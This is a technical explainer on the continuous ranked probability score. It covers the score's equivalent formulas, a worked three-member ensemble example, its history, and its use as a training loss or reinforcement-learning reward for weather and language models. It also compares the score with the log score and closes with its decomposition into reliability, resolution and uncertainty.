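# The continuous ranked probability score as a reward: what it rewards, how it decomposes and where it fails as a training target

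## The score and how to compute it

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a forecast predicted a number when the forecast is a probability distribution rather than a single value. It is zero if the forecast put all its probability on the value that occurred, and it grows as the probability lies further from that value. Meteorologists use it to compare forecasting systems. Leutbecher and Haiden write in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* that it plays an important role in guiding development at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). More recently, developers have begun to train weather models and language models on it.

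A point forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature is a single value, such as five degrees. A *predictive distribution* instead assigns probabilities to all possible values. It is most convenient to write it as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(z) is the probability that the temperature is at or below z. F rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. Many forecasters have no formula for F and instead provide an *ensemble*, a finite set of sampled values called *members*. The ensemble represents the distribution that gives each member equal probability. A weather centre gets members by running a simulation repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions, and one can get them from a language model by sampling several answers to the same question.

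A *scoring rule* takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. For a yes/no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gave rain a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The CRPS extends the Brier score to forecasts of numerical quantities. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

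Sources differ on the sign of the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it with a leading minus sign, as a reward to maximise, and note that most users flip the sign. Under the usual convention, lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

### Three forms of one score

Pick any threshold z and ask whether the outcome y will fall at or below it. The forecast already contains a probability for "yes", namely F(z), so the Brier score applies. Adding up the Brier scores over every possible threshold gives the CRPS:

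CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The symbol 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Plotted against z, it is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. The score measures how far the forecast's curve departs from this step. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, an ECMWF memo (Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), describes the score as the area between the two curves, which is a good picture but slightly inaccurate, because the formula squares the gaps. Without the squaring, the score would equal the average distance between the forecast's values and the outcome, and a forecaster would do best by naming a single value, the median, and reporting no uncertainty.

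An equivalent form contains no integral at all. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and the forecast has a finite mean, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E stands for the average over draws. As Kent and Turner (2026), in *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, explain it, the distance to the outcome penalises error, and the distance between draws rewards spread.

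The two formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds between them, so an expected distance is the integral over z of the probability that z separates the two numbers. A threshold z separates the draws X and X′ with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)). It separates X from the outcome y with probability F(z) if z is below y and 1 − F(z) if z is above. Subtracting half the first probability from the second leaves F(z) − F(z)(1 − F(z)) = F(z)² below y and (1 − F(z))² above it, which are the squared gaps in the integral.

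A forecaster cannot exploit the spread reward by making the forecast enormously wide. The distance from X to X′ is at most the distance from X to y plus the distance from y to X′, so half the average distance between draws can never exceed the average distance to the outcome. The score therefore never falls below zero, and a very wide forecast has an error penalty larger than its spread reward.

The remaining form works with quantiles. The quantile of F at level α is the value below which the outcome falls with probability α, according to the forecast. If someone names q as that quantile, the *quantile loss* is α(y − q) when the outcome lands above q and (1 − α)(q − y) when it lands below. At level 0.9, a value that is one unit too low costs nine times as much as a value one unit too high. *CRPS Learning* (2021) gives the link:

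CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ QL(F⁻¹(α), y) dα, over levels α from 0 to 1

Here QL is the quantile loss at level α and F⁻¹(α) is the forecast's quantile. The threshold form cuts the space between the curves into vertical strips, and the quantile form cuts it into horizontal ones. The factor of 2 is easy to leave out. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, print the formula without it, crediting Laio and Tamea (2007), and code copied from there would return half the score. Halving every score doesn't change how two models rank, but it makes comparisons with figures from other papers misleading.

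### One ensemble by hand

For an ensemble of m members x₁, …, x_m, the averages in the distance form become sums. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, a guide to a software package for the statistics language R, give the result:

CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

This is the *ordinary* ensemble formula. Other versions, such as the fair CRPS, use a different divisor for the second sum to account for the ensemble's finite size.

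*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example that is convenient for checking code, with members 3, 4 and 8 and outcome 5. The distances to the outcome are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The distances between the three pairs of members are 1, 5 and 4, which sum to 10. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 20, and dividing by 2 × 3² = 18 gives 1.111. The score is 2 − 1.111 = 0.889.

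The threshold form should give the same number. F rises by a third at each member, and the step rises at 5:

| Thresholds | F | Step | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 4 to 5 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 5 to 8 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 3 | 3/9 |

Outside this range the curves coincide. The contributions add up to 8/9, or 0.889.

Quantile losses provide another way to check the score, using a quantile level for each member. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) assigns level (k − 0.5)/K to the k-th lowest of K members. Here the levels are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the losses are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2. Twice the average loss is again 8/9.

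Any method works for three members, but with thousands the double sum is slow because its running time grows with the square of the ensemble size. Jordan and colleagues' package sorts the members and then computes a single sum, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of members.

### Familiar scores as special cases

If the forecast is a single value x, it has no spread, and the CRPS equals the absolute error |x − y|. We can therefore compare point forecasts and distributions on the same scale. The score has the same unit as the outcome, so a temperature forecast is scored in degrees.

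Suppose instead that the outcome can only be 0 or 1, and the forecast gives probability p to 1. The forecast's curve is flat at 1 − p between 0 and 1, and matches the step everywhere else. If the outcome is 1, the step is at 0 in that range and the squared gap is (1 − p)². If the outcome is 0, the step is at 1 and the squared gap is p². In both cases the CRPS equals the squared gap, which is the Brier score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python package scoringrules, notes that some texts define the Brier score by summing over both categories, which doubles it.

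For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

An outcome exactly at the mean scores 0.23σ, and one two standard deviations away scores 1.45σ. The score is above zero even at the mean because the forecast also assigns probability to other values.

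If a forecast F gives the right probabilities, the outcome is itself a draw from F. Its average distance from X then equals E|X − X′|, and subtracting half of that leaves an average score of ½ E|X − X′|. For a normal distribution this is σ/√π, about 0.56σ. A forecaster who knows that temperatures are normally distributed around 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and reports that distribution, averages 1.13 degrees. Reporting only "5" gives a worse average of 1.60, the mean absolute error. Without better information, no forecaster can bring the average down to zero.

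### Where the score came from

The CRPS began as a way to reward people for their forecasts. In the 1960s and 1970s, statisticians thought of scores as reward systems that would induce human experts to state their judgements as probabilities, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). Most scoring rules covered single events or lists of categories. Some covered continuous quantities, but Matheson and Winkler objected in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973) that these depended only on the probability density at the value that occurred, so a forecast earned nothing for probability placed close to that value.

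In Matheson and Winkler's remedy, an experimenter asks a subject for a distribution, picks a threshold, and pays by the quadratic score on whether the value falls at or below it. A subject who does not know the threshold should answer honestly at all of them. But the payment depends on an arbitrary choice of threshold, so Matheson and Winkler integrated over every threshold and paid the total. They also allowed weights, so that an experimenter could make some range of values count for more. With equal weights on a finite set of thresholds, the result is equivalent to the ranked probability score, an existing rule for ordered categories. The CRPS is the continuous version of that score.

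They built another family of rules in the same way from quantile levels, starting from the problem of a newsboy who must decide how many papers to order. They called the two families completely different, but the quantile form shows that the families overlap, because with even weights the quantile losses and the quadratic scores add up to the same total, apart from the factor of 2.

The score is usually cited to the 1976 journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. According to a footnote in the 1973 report, Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule in a different way. In slides from 2004, Gneiting still described the score's origins as unclear and also listed later work by Staël von Holstein (1977) and Unger (1985). Gneiting and Raftery say a lack of closed formulas held back its use, because people had to integrate numerically. Atmospheric scientists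 took it up in earnest from about 2000, when Hersbach published on its use for ensemble forecasts.

### Two ways to train on it

A model can learn from the CRPS as a *loss*, by differentiating the score with respect to the model's parameters, or as a *reward*, by using reinforcement learning to maximize the negative of the score.

The loss is simplest when a network outputs the parameters of a known distribution, such as μ and σ. Training then differentiates the closed-form formula for the score, and Jordan and colleagues list such formulas for more than twenty families. When no family fits, developers add random noise to the network's inputs, and each draw of noise produces a different ensemble member. *STIPP* (2026), which corrects weather forecasts over the French Alps, runs its network several times per training step and scores the resulting ensemble against the observation. Kent and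 Turner note that two members are often enough in practice.

Under the ordinary formula, the gradient pulls every member of the 3, 4, 8 ensemble towards the outcome, 5. Moving a member a small distance towards 5 lowers the score by 1/9 of that distance for the members at 3 and 8, and by 1/3 for the member at 4. The pull on the outer two is weaker because moving them inwards also reduces the spread, which raises the score. On a single case, nothing stops the members from converging on the outcome. The ensemble keeps its spread in training because similar inputs come with different outcomes, which pull the members in different directions.

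This approach is now common in weather forecasting. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) lists AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 among the models trained with a CRPS loss. The approach is appealing partly because each ensemble member takes one pass through the network, which makes forecasting much faster than with generative models (*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, 2026).

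Using the CRPS as a loss requires recorded outcomes and a forecaster whose distribution, or whose members, change smoothly with its parameters. Models that write in discrete tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, do not obviously qualify, because a sampled token cannot change by a small amount. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) passes an approximate gradient through the sampling step, which introduces some bias. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) avoids sampling outputs. It computes F at a few randomly chosen thresholds from the language model's own token probabilities, and weights each squared gap by the inverse of that threshold's probability of being chosen. The gradient is then unbiased for the full CRPS, so a language model can train on the CRPS without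 any reward. Matheson and Winkler had noticed the same thing about their experimenter, who could have paid on one random threshold without changing the mathematics.

When the CRPS is used as a reward, only the probability of producing each *rollout*, or sampled output, needs to be differentiable. A policy-gradient algorithm makes rollouts with higher rewards more likely. In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reasons about how much faster a candidate program will run on a graphics chip than a reference program, then states probabilities for eight ordered ranges of speedup. Each rollout receives 1 minus the CRPS, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 1 if its predicted range is correct. A rollout without a readable forecast receives no reward. The user supplies a format for the forecast, a rule for unreadable answers and the measured outcome.

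Park and colleagues have each rollout output a single number and treat the twelve numbers for one question as the ensemble. The negative CRPS then applies to the whole group, so the user must also supply a rule for dividing it among the rollouts.

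## What the expected reward favours

Training responds to the average score over many outcomes, so what matters is which forecast has the best average. Suppose the outcome is a random draw Y from a true distribution G, and the forecaster reports F. At a threshold z, the outcome falls at or below z with probability G(z), and the squared gap is then (1 − F(z))². Otherwise the squared gap is F(z)². Its average at z is

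G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G)

and integrating over all thresholds gives

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz

The second integral does not depend on F and equals the expected score of reporting G. The first integral is never negative, and it is zero only if F and G are the same distribution. (Two cumulative distribution functions that differ at one threshold also differ on a short stretch just above it, which makes the integral positive.) The CRPS is therefore strictly proper whenever G has a finite mean, so reporting G has a better expected score than reporting any other distribution.

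The first integral is the *Cramér distance* between F and G, although some authors use that name for its square root. Nobody observes G, so nobody can compute this distance directly. But the score differs from it, on average, only by an amount that the forecaster doesn't control, so lowering the average score lowers the average Cramér distance by exactly as much. (The next section applies the same identity to all the occasions on which a model issues a given forecast.)

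In the earlier temperature example, outcomes were normal around 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the perfect forecast averaged 1.13 degrees. A forecaster who gets the spread right but centres the distribution on 6 averages 1.27. The one-degree bias adds only 0.14 because the gap between the curves is squared, which makes small gaps very small.

### Too narrow or too wide

Strict propriety means that the true distribution has a better expected score than any other forecast. It doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank, and a model with limited data or the wrong shape of distribution can produce only wrong forecasts. Training leads it to the forecast with the smallest average Cramér distance from the truth among those it can reach, so the errors it ends up making depend on how much each kind of error adds to that distance.

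Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that, within a *scale family*, a forecast that is too wide by some factor always has a worse expected CRPS than one that is too narrow by the same factor. A scale family is a set of distributions that differ only by stretching, such as the normal distributions with mean zero.

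The proof compares forecasts with spreads 2 and 0.5 when the true spread is 1. Swapping forecast and truth leaves the Cramér distance unchanged, so a forecast of 2 for a truth of 1 is as far off as a forecast of 1 for a truth of 2. The latter is a forecast of 0.5 for a truth of 1 with the horizontal axis stretched by two. The distance is an area, so this stretch doubles it, and the wide forecast's excess score is exactly twice the narrow one's. With spreads of 3 and 1/3, it would be three times as large.

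For normal distributions, we can check this against a formula in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019), which gives the average CRPS of one normal distribution when another is true. If the mean is correct, the true spread is 1 and the reported spread is s, the average is √(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π. The table also shows the *log score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave the outcome. Minimising the log score on training data is maximum likelihood estimation, the traditional way to fit a statistical model.

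| Reported spread | Average CRPS | Excess CRPS over the truth | Excess log score over the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.117 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 (true) | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.033 | 0.469 | 0.92 |

The CRPS tends to favour forecasts that are too narrow over ones that are too wide, while the log score often does the reverse. The CRPS limits the penalty for narrowness, so a forecast with no spread averages 0.798, the same as a normal forecast with a spread of 2.83. Under the log score, the penalty for narrowness has no limit, and the penalty for excessive width is comparatively small. The log score's preference depends on the family, however. Buchweitz and colleagues show that it favours the wide forecast for normal, exponential, Laplace and several other scale families, and the narrow one for the inverse gamma. For errors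 of location, the CRPS penalises upward and downward shifts of the same size equally.

The theorem compares errors of equal *factor*. For errors of equal *amount*, the result reverses in the normal case, where a spread of 1.5 has an excess of 0.028 and a spread of 0.5 has an excess of 0.046. It is therefore too strong to say that the CRPS rewards overconfidence.

Despite the theorem, a forecaster who is unsure of the spread can have reason to report a larger one. Suppose the true spread is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the forecaster must report a single normal distribution. The geometric mean of the two spreads is 1, but the best report is about 1.15 under the CRPS and 1.46 under the log score. Both scores favour some widening, the CRPS less than the log score. Buchweitz and colleagues derive a result in the same direction for exponential distributions when the spread may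 shift between training and use.

Buchweitz and colleagues also looked for the asymmetry in real forecasts. They took ten leading forecasters from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state from dozens of teams. They ranked the ten under each score for every state, date and horizon, then averaged the ranks. The four with the widest forecasts all ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, with an average difference of 2 places, while the four with the narrowest ranked at least as high under the CRPS, with an average difference of 1.75 places. One team was sixth by the log score and second by the CRPS.

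The same pattern appeared among the top 50 entrants in the M5 competition, in which teams forecast retail sales. In both cases the teams had submitted quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to construct densities for the log score, and this may explain some of the disagreement. Real teams' forecasts also differ in more than their width.

A test on climate models isolates the effect of width better. For 30 models of summer temperature extremes, Buchweitz and colleagues first shifted each model's distribution at each location to the correct mean. Where a distribution was too wide, they replaced it with one too narrow by the same factor, and the average Cramér distance improved for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they replaced it with one too wide by the same factor, and the distance that corresponds to the log score improved for all 30. The theorem did not guarantee these results,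 because the simulated and observed distributions did not belong to one scale family.

### Credit for near misses

The scores also differ in how they treat probability close to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 5, and two forecasters each gave it a probability of 10%. The first put the other 90% on 6, and the second put it on 20. The log score is 2.30 for both, because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome. The CRPS is 0.81 for the first forecaster and 12.15 for the second. Matheson and Winkler devised the CRPS to be sensitive to distance in this way.

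Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper score that does, up to rescaling. Some regard this as a virtue because they think a forecast should be judged only on what happened. Buchweitz and colleagues point out that scores derived from real decisions often depend on the rest of the distribution too. A similar dispute concerns the log score's infinite loss when an outcome occurs that the forecast ruled out completely. Defenders say this encourages careful thought about unlikely events, while critics say people then have to make up tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite loss.

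Credit for near misses is useful if being close has some value. A flood forecast that is ten centimetres off is nearly as good as a correct one. Such credit can also help a model learn, because a bad forecast scores better as it moves towards the outcome, even before it gives the outcome any probability.

But the CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome even when the nearby values can't occur. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The correct forecast has an average CRPS of 2.5, and certainty in 0 averages 5. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 9 averages 3.52, although it rules out both possible values. Its log score is infinite every time. The correct forecast still has the best CRPS, but a model that can't represent two separate peaks will put probability between them and get a respectable score.

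### Units, and the scaled CRPS

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so an average over different cases gives more weight to the more volatile ones. Bolin and Wallin consider two normal quantities with true spreads of 0.1 and 1. Reporting twice the correct spread worsens the expected CRPS by 0.009 for the steady quantity and by 0.092 for the volatile one, about ten times as much for the same relative error. If two forecasters each specialise in one of the quantities and are equally good at their specialities, the one who specialises in the volatile quantity gets the better average. A forecaster can also get a better average by skipping the volatile cases, so comparisons should use the same cases for everyone.

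Bolin and Wallin give a practical example using a model of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing the 20 or so segments with the largest predicted counts halved the average CRPS. A model chosen by that average would therefore be chosen mostly for how well it predicts counts on the busiest streets.

Sometimes the user wants cases with larger errors to carry more weight. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases by county, where large counties have larger counts and larger errors. Giving every county equal weight would make a person in a small county matter more than a person in a large one.

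If the weighting is unwanted, the simplest remedy is to divide the CRPS by a constant. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, divides the CRPS on each dataset by the standard deviation of that dataset's training outcomes. This puts the datasets on a common scale without changing how models rank within any of them. *Zeus* (2026), which presents a general-purpose forecasting model, follows another common practice, dividing by the score of a seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

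Dividing by something that depends on the outcomes is riskier, and Bolin and Wallin warn that such *skill scores* are generally improper. As an extreme example, suppose the outcome is 1 or 10 with equal probability. Dividing each score by the outcome, to measure relative error, gives scores on the small outcome ten times the weight, so the best report gives the value 1 a probability of 10/11 instead of 1/2. The distortion is usually slight when the divisor is a total over a large test set, but a reward that divides each score by its own outcome has the full distortion. Training on that reward will teach the model to report the distorted probabilities.

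Constants also do nothing about cases of different volatility within a single dataset. For these, Bolin and Wallin propose the *scaled CRPS*. With the sign set so that lower is better, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the error relative to the spread that the forecast itself claimed. The second grows with that spread, which stops a forecaster from excusing every error by claiming enormous uncertainty. Bolin and Wallin prove that this score is strictly proper too, and that a small error proportional to the true spread costs the same whatever the true spread is. Computing it takes the same two averages as the CRPS, so it works on samples.

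A test of the scaled CRPS used 500 simulated series of 600 observations each, with volatility that drifted over time. The task was to pick the correct model over ones with the wrong spread. The scaled CRPS and the log score picked correctly about equally often, and the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse. All three scores are proper, so each would pick the correct model given enough data, but the scaled CRPS and the log score need less data than the ordinary CRPS.

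The scaled CRPS requires a positive spread, so it can't score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all coincide. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm that generates the score, but they leave open how to choose the constant and how the score behaves when used to fit a model rather than to compare models. Scaling also changes how the score treats errors in the spread, as well as how it weights cases. For a normal distribution, reporting half the true spread has an excess of 0.23 and reporting double has an excess of 0.14, so the scaled CRPS penalises a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide, as the log score does.

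### Training the same model on both scores

The cleanest comparison comes from weather forecasting. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) corrected ECMWF temperature forecasts at 11 sites in central Europe, using regressions that turned the ensemble's mean and spread into a predictive distribution. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 311 combinations of site and lead time, once by minimising the CRPS and once by maximum likelihood.

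When Gebetsberger and colleagues used a normal distribution, training on the CRPS and training by maximum likelihood gave different forecasts. At an Alpine site they examined closely, training on the CRPS gave narrower forecasts at every lead time. At some lead times, its 90% intervals contained too few observations, while those from maximum likelihood contained too many. The observed temperatures had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Switching to Student's t distribution, which has adjustable tails, made the two methods' forecasts almost the same. The switch improved the CRPS in 80% of the regressions trained on the CRPS and in 86% of those trained by likelihood.

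A calculation shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose the truth is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The model can only report normal distributions, so no choice of score can make its forecast exactly right. Maximum likelihood matches the true standard deviation because the log score of a normal distribution contains the squared error, which gives rare large errors great weight. The CRPS is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.18. The CRPS fit's 90% interval contains 86% of outcomes, compared with 90% for the maximum likelihood fit, but its 50% interval is more accurate, containing 55% of outcomes compared with 61%.

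When the assumed distribution has the right shape, maximum likelihood has a slight advantage over minimising the CRPS. Gebetsberger and colleagues simulated 5,000 observations from a known distribution and repeated this 1,000 times. Both methods recovered the true coefficients, but the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. Jordan and colleagues found the same for the standard deviation of a normal distribution, using samples of 500.

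When training neural networks, the choice of score also affects how stable training is. For a normal forecast, the gradient of the log score with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance. If the model reports a spread of 0.1 and misses by 1, the gradient is 100. The corresponding gradient of the CRPS never exceeds 1 in size, so one outlier can't shift the model far. *Moirai 2.0* (2025), which describes a time-series forecasting model, gives a similar reason for replacing likelihood with the quantile loss. It says that likelihood training may suffer from collapsing or exploding variances and from unstable gradients when there are outliers. The new version also changed other parts of the design, so its results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

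On average, Gebetsberger and colleagues' regressions did best on the score used to train them, but this pattern is less reliable for large pre-trained models. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned TabPFN, a network that predicts from tables of data, on a range of proper scores. Several came from the energy score family, which raises the distances in the CRPS formula to a power β, with β = 1 giving the CRPS itself. The model trained with β = 0.5 was among the best for every β they evaluated, including 1.

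Their benchmark, *ScoringBench* (2026), has a similar result on 101 datasets. Among fine-tuned versions of TabPFN, the one with the best average CRPS rank had been trained on a different score, which replaces the squared gap at each threshold with a logarithmic penalty. The differences among the leading models were very small. Landsgesell and colleagues recommend treating the training score as a *hyperparameter*, a setting chosen by trying several values. They don't identify the cause but suggest that the score may interact with the model's capacity and the length of training.

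### Choosing between them

A model that only produces samples can be trained with the CRPS but not with the log score, which needs a density. If the model has a density and there is good reason to trust its shape, maximum likelihood makes slightly better use of the data. More often, it is unclear whether the shape is right. Fitting the model with both scores is then an easy test, because a clear disagreement about the spread is a sign that the shape is wrong. In that case, changing the shape will probably help more than changing the score.

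Otherwise the choice of score should depend on how errors affect the person using the forecast. The CRPS suits a user whose losses grow with the distance between forecast and outcome, in the outcome's own units. The log score suits a user who cares about ratios of probabilities, such as a bettor or an insurer, for whom one in a thousand is very different from one in a hundred thousand (a later section covers rare outcomes). If the cases differ greatly in volatility and should count equally, the log score and the scaled CRPS both work, and the scaled CRPS doesn't need a density. Developers can also train on one score and select the final model by another.

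The CRPS penalises overconfidence only weakly, so anyone who trains on it should also check how often outcomes fall inside the model's intervals. In the standard normal example, reporting half the true spread raises the average CRPS by only 8%, but the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome just 59% of the time.

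## Splitting the average score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A model can have a poor average CRPS because its forecasts don't distinguish one situation from another, or because they do but give the wrong probabilities. These faults need different fixes, and splitting the average into three terms shows which one a model has.

### Grouping occasions by the forecast issued

Collect all the occasions on which a model issues one particular forecast F, and let G_F be the distribution of the outcomes on those occasions. The identity from the previous section applies within this group, with G_F as the true distribution, so the group's average score is

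∫ (F − G_F)² dz + ∫ G_F(1 − G_F) dz

Averaged over all the forecasts the model issues, the first integral is the *reliability term*. The second needs one more step. Let Ḡ be the distribution of all outcomes together. At a threshold z, the yes/no question of whether the outcome falls at or below z has an overall variance of Ḡ(1 − Ḡ). This total is the average variance within groups, G_F(1 − G_F), plus the variance between groups, (G_F − Ḡ)². The within-group part is therefore the total minus the between-group part, and integrating over z gives

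average CRPS = E ∫ (F − G_F)² dz − E ∫ (G_F − Ḡ)² dz + ∫ Ḡ(1 − Ḡ) dz

where E stands for the average over the forecasts issued. The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order.

Reliability is the average Cramér distance between a forecast and the distribution of outcomes when the model issues that forecast. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average distance between the distribution of outcomes after each forecast and the overall distribution, Ḡ, so it is large if different forecasts are followed by different outcomes. Uncertainty is the score of always forecasting Ḡ. It is the same for every forecaster scored on the same outcomes, except when the forecaster can influence them (a later section covers this). The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) and much other recent work call the first two terms miscalibration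 and discrimination.

Murphy derived the split for the Brier score in 1973. Bröcker later proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every proper score can be split the same way.

### A signal and some noise

Suppose an outcome is the sum of a signal, which a forecaster may see in advance, and noise, which nobody can. The two are independent and normal, each with mean zero and variance 1. Outcomes then have variance 2, and the formula σ/√π from the first section gives an uncertainty term of √2/√π, or 0.798. The table compares five forecasters. The one who sees half the signal knows one of the signal's two independent parts, each with variance 0.5, which leaves a variance of 1.5 unexplained.

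| Forecaster | Average CRPS | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the overall distribution | 0.798 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees half the signal variance, right spread | 0.691 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Sees the whole signal, right spread | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 |
| Sees the whole signal, half the right spread | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 |
| Sees the whole signal, reports a single value | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

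The first three forecasters are all perfectly reliable, including the one who knows nothing about the individual case, so a reliability term of zero is not evidence of skill. The last three have the same resolution because each of their forecasts reveals the signal completely, whatever its spread.

The reward ranks the overconfident forecaster with the whole signal (0.610) above the reliable one with half of it (0.691). It gives reliability and resolution equal weight, so a training step that adds 0.02 to the reliability term and 0.03 to resolution raises the reward even though it worsens calibration. In this example, the better-informed forecaster stays ahead until its reported spread falls below 0.22 of the correct value, where its 90% intervals contain only 29% of outcomes.

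Whether this ranking is sensible depends on how the forecast is used. Someone who knows about the overconfidence can double the spread and get a score of 0.564, but nobody can recover the missing half of the signal from the other forecaster's reports. A user who takes the intervals at face value may still be better off with the reliable forecaster, especially if outcomes outside an interval have serious consequences.

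The same choice arises with real forecasts. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) compared forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on a stock index future. They scored them with the quantile loss at that level, which has the same three-term split. A model that used intraday trading data scored 4.02, with a reliability term of 0.27 and a resolution term of 1.83. A simple rule that repeated the 1% quantile of the last 250 days scored 5.11, with a reliability term of 0.08 and a resolution term of 0.54. A standard calibration test rejected the first model but not the second. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules built on such tests could reject the more informative forecast.

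### Estimating the terms

In real data nobody knows G_F. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, showed that three average scores are enough: the score of the forecasts as issued, the score of a *recalibrated* version with the systematic errors removed, and the score of a reference forecast, usually the overall distribution of outcomes. Then

- reliability = score as issued − recalibrated score
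- resolution = reference score − recalibrated score
- uncertainty = reference score

These terms always add up to the average score. The hard part is choosing how to recalibrate, and most published methods differ mainly in that choice.

Murphy's version suits a forecaster who uses only a few distinct probabilities. It replaces each probability with the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster gave it. Continuous probabilities must first be grouped into bins. Siegert tried this on 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one. Five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022, while recalibrating the same forecasts with a logistic curve gave 0.010.

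**Identical forecasts.** Candille and Talagrand (2005), in *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems for a scalar variable*, extended Murphy's method to the CRPS. They group the cases with exactly the same predictive distribution and replace that distribution with the empirical distribution of the group's outcomes. This follows the derivation above exactly, but it fails when every forecast is different, as is normal for ensembles. Each group then contains one case, so the recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on the outcome that occurred and scores zero. The reliability term therefore equals the entire CRPS, however good the forecasts are. Grouping similar forecasts avoids this, but the result then depends on how similar they have to be. Candille and Talagrand acknowledged that the limited number of cases severely restricts the method's accuracy, and suggested an earlier method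 by Hersbach as a possible compromise.

**The rank histogram and Hersbach's method.** A *rank histogram* shows how often 0, 1, ..., m of an ensemble's m members lie below the outcome. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, every count is equally likely and the histogram is flat. The counts cluster at both ends if the members are too close together, in the middle if they are too far apart, and at one end if the ensemble is biased.

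Hersbach's method, published in 2000, uses similar information but also accounts for the distances between ensemble members. With the m members of each case sorted, the forecast's cumulative distribution equals ℓ/m between the ℓ-th member and the next. Let g be the average width of this gap over all cases, and o the share of its total width that lies above the outcome. For a reliable ensemble, o should be close to ℓ/m. The reliability term is the sum of g(ℓ/m − o)² over the gaps, plus similar terms for outcomes outside the ensemble. Uncertainty is the average score from always forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes, and resolution is reliability plus uncertainty minus the ensemble's average score.

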